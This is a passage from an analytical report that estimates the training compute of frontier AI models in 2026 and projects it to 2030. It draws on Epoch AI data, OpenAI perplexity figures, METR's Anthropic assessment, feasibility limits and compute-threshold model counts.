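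| Chance that the run would be public | Odds multiplied by | 50% becomes | 70% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *d* = 0 | 1 | 50% | 70% |
| *d* = 0.2 | 0.8 | 44% | 65% |
| *d* = 0.9 | 0.1 | 9% | 19% |

The more open developers are about their training runs, the more strongly their silence counts as evidence against a larger run. Silence is never evidence for one, because 1 − *d* can't be more than 1. A forecaster who argues that laboratories are quiet because they have a much larger run has to assume instead that developers without one are more likely to say so than developers with one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, once volunteered that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost only "a few $10M's to train". But OpenAI and xAI have both advertised their largest runs, so the opposite assumption seems more realistic.

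The value of *d* has probably fallen far since Lyzhov's search in 2021, when leading laboratories still described their biggest systems in papers. In 2026 it depends on the developer and the model. OpenAI disclosed the number of chips when it released Astra, and might do so again for another flagship. For internal models like Anthropic's three, *d* could easily be 0.2 or less.

It also depends on how long ago the run ended, since a run that finished in November has had little time to become public. But a forecaster shouldn't multiply by 1 − *d* again for every month without a disclosure. A company with a policy of not publishing compute won't publish it next month either, so another month without a disclosure adds almost no evidence.

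### Estimates from benchmark scores

Epoch AI used benchmark scores to estimate Claude 3 Opus's training compute at 1.6e25 FLOP. The same method contributed to its estimate for Gemini Ultra. The method's average error, a factor of 2.2, is tolerable for estimating one model's training compute, but the method has a more serious problem when used to measure growth.

The curve that converts scores to compute comes from a fixed set of reference models, which Epoch AI limited to those at least as compute-efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. A later model with better training methods gets higher scores from the same compute, so the curve overestimates its compute. If a developer used the same compute every year while its efficiency improved 3x a year, the common estimate, its imputed compute would follow a 3x-a-year trend even though its actual compute hadn't grown.

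Epoch AI avoided this error. It did not impute a figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro because the model was newer than the others and the result would probably have been too high. It also left out reasoning models such as o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which use extra compute when answering and may therefore score higher for a given amount of training. Almost every leading model of 2026 would be excluded for one of these two reasons.

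The estimate of 1.5e26 FLOP for Claude Opus 4 is circular in a different way. Epoch AI started from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it thought had probably used 1e25 to 4e25 FLOP. Claude Sonnet 4 might be a scaled-up version of that model, and Opus 4 is larger still, so Epoch AI arrived at a probable range of 5e25 to 2e26. It added that Opus 4 could be comparable in scale to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. The estimate already includes a guess that Anthropic was scaling up, perhaps about as fast as its competitors, so it is not independent evidence that Anthropic kept pace.

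The resulting growth rate is also very uncertain. From Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the central estimates imply growth of 6.3x a year. Even if the figure for Claude 3 Opus is exactly right, the range for Opus 4 allows anything from 2.6x to 8x a year (arithmetic).

### The estimate for Claude Mythos 5

One estimate on an online forum puts the pre-training compute of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model of June 2026, at 1.3e27 FLOP. The 3x-a-year line from Grok 4 had reached about 1.4e27 FLOP by then, so the estimate looks like good support for the trend. If the estimate is right, Mythos 5 was trained with more compute than Astra.

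However, the figure comes from a projection of how large a model each year's hardware could run for users, not from anything known about Anthropic's training run. The projection starts with the memory in Nvidia's server racks, which limits the size of a model that has to answer quickly. Its estimate for 2026 is about 10 trillion parameters, of which an eighth, or 1.3 trillion, are active for any one token. At six operations per active parameter per token, 1.3e27 FLOP corresponds to about 170 trillion tokens of training data, or almost 130 for each active parameter (arithmetic).

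Errors in the model's estimated size have a large effect on the compute estimate. If the amount of data rises in proportion to the active parameters, compute rises with the square of the number of active parameters, so a model with half as many would have used a quarter of the compute. The forecaster says only that the hypothetical 2026 model is "probably" Mythos 5, and possibly GPT-5.5 as well.

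Prices provide a rough check. Mythos 5 costs $10 per million input tokens, twice as much as Claude Opus 4.6. The forecaster thinks Mythos 5 probably has no more than twice the active parameters of Opus 4.6, and used no more than four times the pre-training compute of Opus 4. But Epoch AI estimates 1.5e26 for Opus 4, and four times that is 6e26, less than half the forum figure. Even the top of Epoch AI's range gives 8e26, so at least one of these estimates must be wrong.

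Prices aren't a reliable guide to size either. Mythos was first priced at about five times as much as Anthropic's earlier models, and some commentators inferred that it was about five times larger. By the square rule, a model five times larger would take 25 times the compute, while one twice as large would take four times. But prices include a profit margin, which Anthropic can change regardless of a model's size.

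The match with the 3x line may also be partly built in, because the same forecaster fills gaps in the information about Anthropic's data centres by assuming that their power grows about 3x a year. The estimate would be speculative at best on Epoch AI's scale, so it would be unwise to treat a 1.3e27 model as an observed one.

### What the data centres could have trained

In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that xAI was aiming to expand Colossus 2, its data centre in Memphis, to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. This unit expresses the combined peak speed of different chips as a number of H100s. At 35% utilisation for 100 days, such a site could perform

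$$1.4\times10^{6} \times 10^{15} \times 0.35 \times 8.64\times10^{6} \approx 4.2\times10^{27}\ \text{FLOP}$$

where 8.64 million is the number of seconds in 100 days. With 1.5 million H100-equivalents, the total would be 4.5e27, almost twice the compute on the 3x-a-year line in December 2026.

This calculation shows what the site could do once it reached its target. A real training run of that size would require xAI to install all the chips, connect them and devote them to one model for more than three months. Instead, xAI has been renting capacity to a competitor, Anthropic, which agreed to take all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. The two sites together had only about 550,000 at the end of 2025.

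The other large developers had enough chips too. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity five of them used in December 2025, whether they owned it or rented it. The last two columns show how long each would have needed for a run of 2.3e27 FLOP at 35% utilisation (arithmetic):

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% interval | Days with all its chips | Days with a quarter of them |
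|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 44 | 175 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 48 | 192 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 64 | 256 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 76 | 305 |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 124 | 495 |

A 3x-a-year trend from Grok 4 was therefore physically possible. So was a 5x trend, since OpenAI's chips could have performed 5.3e27 FLOP in 100 days, more than the 4.8e27 that trend required. This removes one objection to these trends, that the fleets were too small, but the same chips could have trained many smaller models instead. Epoch AI notes that a million H100-equivalents could handle dozens of runs the size of GPT-4 at once.

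Outsiders have a chip count for only one large run, Astra's. It used 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips, equivalent to about 250,000 H100s, or a seventh of OpenAI's hardware at the end of 2025.

### Compute use and spending

Nobody publishes the size of individual runs, so a company's total compute serves as an imperfect proxy. OpenAI went from about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million two years later, which is roughly 4x a year. Its power use grew only 3x a year, because newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI says the 4x growth roughly matches the trend in frontier training runs. Compute spending has grown about 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI, according to the Epoch AI figures given earlier. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about triple the 2025 total.

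All these totals include inference and experiments as well as final training runs. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024. The compute of the largest run is therefore a product of three quantities:

$$\text{largest run} = \text{total compute} \times \text{research share} \times \text{share of research in that run}$$

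As an example with invented percentages, suppose total compute quadruples in a year while the share used for research falls from 65% to 50%. The largest run grows 3.1x if it keeps its share of research compute, but only 1.5x if that share halves.

OpenAI could also easily have given a single run a larger share of its compute. Its chips at the end of 2025 could have performed about 1.9e28 FLOP in a year at 35% utilisation. Astra's estimated compute is 5% of that, and a run on the 3x line would be 12%.

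Much of the recent growth in Anthropic's compute probably went to serving customers. The company's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's compute spending was set to double from about $3 billion in that quarter to $6 billion in the next. Demand also pushed up prices. The price of a GPU hour has risen about 30% this year, so a company paying the new rate for everything would get only 2.3 times as many hours for three times the money.

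### OpenAI's perplexity figures

In November 2026, OpenAI released some of the measurements it uses to track pre-training. They appear in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token in text that it hasn't seen in training:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i$$

*n* is the number of tokens, and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower value means better predictions. The text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

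GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and a recent model about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, they correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token. Pachocki says that progress accelerated steeply in 2026 and attributes this mostly to long-term investments in research and compute. He knows the figures, so his statement suggests that more compute contributed, but he doesn't say how much more was used or how much of the improvement came from research.

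To work out the compute from the scores, an outsider would need to know how OpenAI's loss falls as compute grows. The usual scaling laws divide the loss into a part that shrinks with more compute and a floor that remains because some of the text is unpredictable. Pachocki says OpenAI doesn't know the floor for this dataset.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute removes 20% of the loss above the floor, and training methods haven't changed since GPT-4. The drop from 0.91 to 0.76 then implies:

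| Assumed floor | Compute relative to GPT-4 | Implied training compute, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6x | 1.3e26 |
| 0.3 | 18x | 3.9e26 |
| 0.5 | 110x | 2.3e27 |

A forecaster who assumed a floor of 0.5 could conclude that OpenAI's new model was exactly on the 3x-a-year line from Grok 4. With a floor of 0, the same score would put the model's training compute well below Grok 3's.

Training methods changed. The blogger thezvi quotes a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, who thinks a large part of the recent acceleration came from using compute more efficiently. Efficiency gains of 3x a year for three years would have the same effect as 27 times as much compute.

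The data have other problems. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi notes that the figures may not correct for this. Dividing the text differently changes the average loss per token even if the model predicts the text equally well. OpenAI has also acknowledged that the held-out dataset is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, though thezvi doubts it.

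Perplexity also doesn't reflect post-training, as Pachocki points out. On OpenAI's chart, the base models of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although the two releases were almost three years apart. That fits the earlier evidence that OpenAI put its effort into reinforcement learning during this period. OpenAI could have spent any amount of compute on reinforcement learning without affecting these scores, so the flat part of the curve doesn't show that total training compute was flat.

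Microsoft has since tested its MAI-2 Base model on the same code with the same tokenizer. It scored 0.819, close to the score of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If Microsoft also published MAI-2's training compute, outsiders would have one recent point for calibrating the scores, though only for Microsoft's training methods.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic gave METR access to information that outsiders lack. According to METR's description, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, this included training-compute figures for pre-training and reinforcement learning, scores for unreleased models and about 15 staff interviews. METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't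 caused this.

METR's result makes it unlikely that Anthropic's training runs suddenly began to grow much faster after October 2025. It doesn't show that they stayed on any particular trend line. If Anthropic's training compute had been growing 4x a year before then, the result would be consistent with growth continuing at 4x, slowing to 2x, or stopping. The result also covers only one company.

In the spring, Benjamin Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos's unusual abilities might come from an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic couldn't sustain. METR's finding makes this a poor explanation for the acceleration as a whole, though one model could still have received an exceptional amount of compute. The finding is another reason to distrust compute estimates based on benchmark scores. If Anthropic's scores rose twice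 as fast without a similar change in compute, a curve fitted to older models would overestimate the growth in compute.

The growth rate of Anthropic's training compute isn't public, either before or after October 2025. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. Anthropic would have these reasons to redact whether its runs were growing quickly or slowly, so the redactions aren't evidence of either.

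## Projections of training compute to 2030

Outsiders know so little about the largest runs of 2026 that a projection to 2030 has to start from an uncertain present. The simplest method is still to extend a line. In 2024 the largest known run was Gemini Ultra's, at 5e25 FLOP, and six more years of growth at 4x a year gave

$$5\times10^{25} \times 4^{6} \approx 2\times10^{29}$$

The alternative to extending a trend line is to model what produces the growth: chips, electricity, training data and money. Such a model can show that a trend would need more of one of these than is likely to exist, which a trend line cannot show. However, most of the model's inputs are also extrapolations.

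### Epoch AI's feasibility study

In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI looked for anything that would physically prevent growth of 4x a year. It estimated the supply of each input in 2030 and worked out the largest training run that this supply would allow:

| Limit | Supply in 2030 | Largest possible run, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 GW | 1e28–3e29 |
| Power across several US sites | 2–45 GW | 2e28–2e30 |
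| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 1e29–5e30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6e28–2e32 |
| Latency | – | 3e30–1e32 |

Power is the tightest limit. A run of 2e29 FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B's training run, which needed 27 MW. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, lower-precision arithmetic to double that, and runs to last three times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 GW. Epoch AI also expected US data centres to have 90 GW by 2030, with 30 GW of that for AI. If the leading company had a third of the AI capacity and used 80% of its share for one run, that run would have 8 GW.

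For chips, the median estimate was 100 million H100-equivalents available for training, enough for 9e29 FLOP. The bottlenecks were high-bandwidth memory and the advanced packaging that joins it to processors.

The data limit is the most uncertain because compute rises with the square of the data. Epoch AI used the common rule of 20 training tokens per parameter. With *D* tokens, the model has *D*/20 parameters, and at six operations per parameter per token the run takes

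$$C = 6 \times \frac{D}{20} \times D = 0.3\,D^{2}$$

The indexed web has roughly 500 trillion tokens of text, enough for a training run of about 8e28 FLOP at 20 tokens per parameter. Images and video raise the limit, and Epoch AI left out synthetic data. But *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), a LessWrong post by Vladimir Nesov, argues that models that use only a small part of their network for each token may need 240 tokens per active parameter. The same text would then support only 6e27 FLOP, or 1.6e29 if developers could repeat all of it five times without much loss (calculated from these figures).

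Latency limits the size of a training run because some steps can't happen at the same time. Data has to pass through a model's layers in order, and one batch has to finish before the next begins. Larger models have more layers and train on more batches, so beyond some size a run couldn't finish in time even with unlimited chips.

Taking the four limits together, Epoch AI concluded that training runs of about 2e29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. The study did not address whether anyone would pay for the cluster, which would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Developers may not train the largest model they can. OpenAI could probably have trained a model near 1e27 FLOP in 2025, but it chose to train a smaller one, GPT-5.

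Some of the study's supply estimates already look low. It estimated that the leading company would have about 10 GW in 2030, but Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that OpenAI internally forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. The study also calculated that a 2e29 run would require about 100 million H100-equivalents worldwide, assuming that one laboratory could get a fifth of them. The world had about 20 million at the end of 2025. If that total grows 2.5x a year, it will pass 100 million before the end of 2027.

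Packaging and memory remain in short supply. According to *Measured from the feed* (2026), the four largest AI chip designers took about 90% of packaging and memory in 2025, but only 12% of advanced logic chips. They can still get more logic chips by outbidding phone makers, but they can't get much more packaging or memory without new factories.

Later estimates are close to the original one. Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, from September 2025, projects clusters costing over $100 billion and training runs of about 1e29 FLOP. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the trend at 10,000 times GPT-4's compute by 2030, which is again 2e29 FLOP, and says chip production could support 100,000 times GPT-4's compute. It adds the condition "if investment is sustained".

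### Where the growth comes from

Epoch AI fitted separate trends to the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run for frontier models since 2018:

| Component | Growth per year | 10th–90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69x | 1.50–1.91x |
| Length of the run | 1.53x | 1.37–1.71x |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41x | 1.36–1.48x |

The three rates multiply to 3.6x a year, while training compute grew 4.2x. They differ because some models lack one or more of the three figures. For the models that have all three, the product grew 4.3x a year. Over the five and a half years from Grok 4 to the end of 2030, growth of 4.2x a year rather than 3.6x would double the projected compute (arithmetic).

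The breakdown is useful because the components have different limits. Adding chips takes more money and making them faster takes engineering, but neither removes the limit on how long a training run can last.

### How long a training run can last

Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a certain date. An earlier start gives more time for training, but commits the run to older chips and methods. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate *r*, a run of *T* years has a value proportional to

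$$T\,e^{-rT}$$

which is highest when *T* = 1/*r*. Epoch AI assumes that better methods reduce the compute needed by 3x a year and that chips deliver 1.35x as much per dollar each year. Then *r* is the natural logarithm of 3 × 1.35, or 1.40, and the best length is 0.71 years. This simplified version reproduces Epoch AI's median of 8.6 months, which has a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2. Faster progress shortens the run. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks methods improve about 4.5x a year, which would bring the limit down to 6.7 months (arithmetic).

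Since 2020, the training time of frontier language models has grown 1.4x a year. At that rate it reaches the limit in May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If run length then stopped growing and nothing replaced it, growth of 5x a year would fall to 5/1.4, or about 3.6x. (The 2.9x given earlier is lower because run length had a larger share of the growth in the data since 2018.)

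Growth in run length may also slow before run length reaches the limit. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* projects that this growth will slow to 10–20% a year through 2030 because developers want to try new ideas sooner. Total training compute would then grow 3.9x to 4.3x a year (arithmetic). Developers could make up for the shorter runs by using more chips, either by building clusters faster or by spreading a run across several of them.

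Training runs for the largest models may have stopped getting longer some time ago. GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra each reportedly trained for about 100 days, although OpenAI has confirmed neither figure. The record for training compute grew 3.0x a year between those two models, within the range that the other components of growth would give on their own. Two unconfirmed durations can't establish that runs stopped getting longer. If they are right, though, the 3x rate would already exclude growth from run length, and a forecaster who uses it as the current rate shouldn't lower it for that reason in 2027.

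### The case for slower growth

Greenblatt's 3.5x a year is the product of growth in spending on the largest runs, which had been about 2.6x a year, and growth in compute per dollar, which had been about 1.35x. He expected even this rate to fall by around 2029 as investment or chip factories reached their limits. In May 2025, he guessed that AI chips used about 15% of factory capacity, which left room for fewer than three doublings before more chips would require more factories.

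Nesov compares whole training systems. The one behind GPT-4 could do 7.2e18 FLOP/s in 2022, and a site in Abilene, Texas, that was being built for OpenAI would reach about 1.1e21 in 2026. That is growth of 3.55x a year. The cost of such a system was growing 2.35x a year, which gives the following projection:

| Year | Cost of the largest training system |
|---|---|
| 2024 | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 | $22–28 billion |
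| 2028 | $140 billion |
| 2030 | $770 billion |

Nesov calls the 2028 figure borderline plausible and thinks the 2030 one probably can't happen unless AI has become far more capable by then. Once spending stops rising, compute grows only as fast as chips get cheaper, about 1.4x a year. The 2028 system could train a model of about 5e28 FLOP, and two more years at the slower rate works out to about 1e29 FLOP by 2030. A commenter on the post argued for 1.56x a year after the slowdown, because chip factories would keep expanding and competition would cut chipmakers' profits.

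These figures show how much compute a system could provide for training. Abilene was to have 400,000 to 500,000 chips, enough for a training run of 4e27 FLOP, but the only estimate for a 2026 OpenAI run is Astra's, at 1e27 FLOP on 100,000 chips.

The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023, according to Epoch AI's dashboard. If sales keep growing at this rate, growth in the world's total stock will also approach 2.5x a year, because the stock consists of past sales. A laboratory's computing power could then grow faster than the stock only if the laboratory took a larger share of it, and a single training run could outgrow the laboratory's total only by using a larger share of that total.

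Epoch AI gives an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple theirs every year while the total triples. Within five years they would have about 80%, and after that they couldn't outgrow the industry. Continuing to grow 4x a year would then require capital spending to more than double annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Even doubling exactly each year works out to $8 trillion in 2030, or around 7% of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

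Construction takes time as well. In a 2025 article cited in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho expect increasing lead times to slow compute scaling. According to the feasibility study, US transmission lines typically take about ten years to complete, and new power plants recently waited five years for a grid connection.

### The case for continued fast growth

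The laboratories can still grow a lot before they reach these limits. The five with the most resources probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and Astra's run used chips equivalent to only a seventh of what OpenAI had then. A developer could therefore make its largest run several times bigger without new chips, and more than ten times bigger if it also gained market share.

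Spending has also grown faster than sceptics expected. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. When Nesov wrote, $140 billion for one training system seemed close to the maximum. Total AI capital spending has since approached $1 trillion a year, about seven times that amount.

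Some of the necessary construction is under way. The largest known AI data centre has computing capacity equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. At 35% utilisation, Hyperion could perform 1.1e28 FLOP in 100 days, more than the 7.8e27 that a 3x-a-year line from Grok 4 gives for that date. In 8.6 months it could perform 2.9e28 FLOP, about as much as a 5x-a-year line gives (arithmetic).

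Forecasts of a slowdown have been premature before. In 2022 Epoch AI assumed that growth would gradually slow to the pace of Moore's law, but Grok 4's training compute exceeded the top of its projected range. Whether spending that looks impossible today becomes feasible depends on what AI earns. The world's workers earn about $60 trillion a year, according to the feasibility study. If AI could do a large part of their work, investors would have good reason to spend trillions on chips.

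Epoch AI's publications differ on how long fast growth in compute can last. It wrote on its dashboard in November 2026 that the trends "appear set to continue through 2030", but in its May newsletter that the scaling of compute "is not sustainable unless the world fundamentally changes soon". These statements are easier to reconcile if growth slows late in the decade. Until about 2028, fast growth can draw on chips that other companies use now and on sites already planned or under construction. After that it depends on revenue that companies have not yet earned, so the case for slower growth is much stronger for 2029 and 2030 than for 2027.

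### How the differences compound

The growth rates in this debate don't seem far apart, but the projections for the end of 2030 do. The table extends them from Grok 4 and from Astra, whose compute it rounds up to 1e27 FLOP (arithmetic):

| Growth per year | From Grok 4, July 2025 | From Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5x | 7.6e28 | 5.3e28 |
| 3x | 2.1e29 | 1.2e29 |
| 3.6x | 5.6e29 | 2.5e29 |
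| 4x | 1.0e30 | 4.0e29 |
| 5x | 3.4e30 | 1.1e30 |
| 4x until the end of 2028, then 2.5x | 3.9e29 | 1.6e29 |

Starting from Grok 4, the 5x-a-year line is twice as high as the 3x-a-year line in December 2026 and 16 times as high at the end of the projection in 2030. An error in the estimate of Grok 4's training compute, however, changes every projection by the same factor. If the estimate is three times too high, so is every figure in the middle column.

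Extrapolating from Grok 4 at 3x a year gives 2e29 FLOP, the same amount Epoch AI judged feasible, but the match is a coincidence because two differences cancel out. A 4x-a-year line starting at 5e25 FLOP at the end of 2024 had reached about 1e26 when Grok 4 came out, and Grok 4 used five times that. Growing at 3x instead of 4x a year for the next five and a half years then lowers the projection by a factor of 4.8.

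The agreement between Epoch AI's estimate and the trend line doesn't confirm either one. Epoch AI estimated how large a training run the available inputs would allow, while the line extrapolates an assumed growth rate. Developers could stop far short of 2e29 FLOP even if the feasibility estimate is right. They could also exceed it if the supply of power and chips has improved as much as it seems to have since 2024.

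The study provides some evidence against the fastest line. If training compute grew 5x a year from Grok 4, the largest run in 2030 would use 3.4e30 FLOP, which is above the top of the 2024 range for power. A forecaster who expects 5x growth to continue until 2030 has to explain where the electricity would come from.

### Errors that grow with distance

The prediction interval for a fitted line treats errors as independent, as if a chip shortage in one year had no effect on the next. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, use a random walk with drift instead:

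$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

In the study, *y* is the logarithm of a technology's cost, μ is the average yearly change in *y*, and *n* is a random shock. Each year's value builds on the previous year's, so a shock shifts all later values.

A forecast τ years ahead then has two sources of error. The future shocks add up, and the average change is itself an estimate from only *m* past changes. If *K* is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, the variance of the error is

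$$K^{2}\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^{2}}{m}\right)$$

The first term grows in proportion to the distance and the second with its square.

The two approaches give very different answers for training compute. Using the estimates given earlier for the largest known models, the year-end record grew by factors of 6.5, 1.4, 19, 1, 10 and 2 from 2020 to 2026, or 3.8x a year on average. The table shows projections for the end of 2030 from the same seven year-end records (arithmetic):

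| Method | Central value | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted line | 3.0e29 | 3.7e28 to 2.5e30 |
| Random walk with drift | 2.2e29 | 4.6e26 to 1.0e32 |

The fitted line and the random walk give nearly the same central value, but the first is uncertain by a factor of 8 either way and the second by a factor of about 470. The random walk's interval is clearly too wide, because its lower end is below the present record, and a record can't fall. Big jumps in this series also tend to be followed by quiet years, so the shocks partly cancel out. But the fitted line's interval is probably too narrow, since a lasting change in spending would shift the training compute of every later model in the same direction.

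Farmer and Lafond had much better grounds for their intervals. Using cost data for 53 technologies, they made forecasts from each point in the data using only what came before it, then compared the errors with those their formula predicted. This let them estimate, for example, a roughly 5% chance that solar panels would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013.

Neither method gives a probability that the process itself will change. Farmer and Lafond didn't model breaks in a trend explicitly, but some of their 53 series contained breaks, so the errors they measured include their effect. They found that breaks weren't large or common enough to make forecasting useless. That is reassuring about the cost of an ordinary technology, but training compute depends on how much a few companies decide to spend. Investors increased funding every year in the record since 2020, so no interval calculated from that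 record can reflect how likely they are to stop. OpenAI's data for 2012 to 2017 contained no slowdown either.

A forecast that models causes can make the same error as one that extends a trend. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts based on time with forecasts based on cumulative production, which treat experience in making a product as the reason its cost falls. In the vast majority of cases, the two methods were wrong in the same direction and by similar amounts. A trend line and a supply model that agree about training compute in 2030 may therefore both be wrong in the same way.

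### Counting models above a threshold

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 1e25 FLOP, so regulators need projections of how many models will exceed that threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 103 to 306 such models by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. For the threshold of 1e26 FLOP in export rules that the Biden administration proposed in its last weeks, the range is 45 to 148, with a median of 81.

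The projections start from the assumption that the total compute used for AI grows about 4.1x a year, a weighted average of a 3.4x forecast (three quarters of the weight) and a historical 6.3x (one quarter). Training of released models gets 40% of the total at first and 30% from 2027. The largest run takes between 5% and 50% of this training compute, and models within a factor of ten of the largest take about 90%. The simulation then draws individual models until it has used up the compute.

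Kumar and Manning call the weighting subjective and test other choices. The growth rates below are calculated from their weights, and the counts are their medians for the end of 2028:

| Growth in AI compute per year | Above 1e25 | Above 1e26 | Above 1e27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7x | 150 | 64 | 15 |
| 4.1x | 165 | 81 | 27 |
| 4.9x | 195 | 101 | 41 |

Going from the slowest to the fastest growth adds 30% to the number of models above 1e25 and almost triples the number above 1e27. Few models are near the higher threshold, so shifting the whole distribution upwards changes that count by a large proportion. The growth rate matters less for the lower threshold, which the leading developers passed years ago.

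If regulators instead covered every new model within a factor of ten of the largest so far, Kumar and Manning's median would be 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028. This relative threshold rises with the largest model, so the growth rate largely cancels out. The count depends mainly on how evenly developers divide the compute, and uncertainty about this gives a 90% range of roughly 6 to 35 models a year.

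Every actual count from 2020 to 2023 fell inside the simulation's 90% intervals. This was a fairly easy test, because Kumar and Manning had fitted the simulation to data from 2017 to 2023 and some of the intervals are wide. For 2023, the interval was 36 to 128 models above 1e23 FLOP, and the actual count was 54.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) makes the dependence on investment explicit. It counts notable models above 1e26 by 2030 in three scenarios:

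| Scenario | Largest training cluster in 2030 | Models above 1e26 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 528 |

The median scenario assumes that training compute continues to grow 4.6x a year. The spread between the scenarios reflects differences in both investment and the number of developers training models near the largest size. Epoch AI lowered the investment in the median and aggressive scenarios after finding that the projected runs in each would together need an unreasonably large amount of electricity in 2030.

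An absolute threshold is simpler for a regulator to apply, because a developer only has to know the compute of its own model. A relative threshold gives the regulator a steadier workload but requires someone to know the size of the largest run. If regulators had used public estimates in December 2026, the cutoff would have been about 5e25 FLOP based on Grok 4 or 1e26 based on Astra, and both would have been too low if there had been a larger, undisclosed run.
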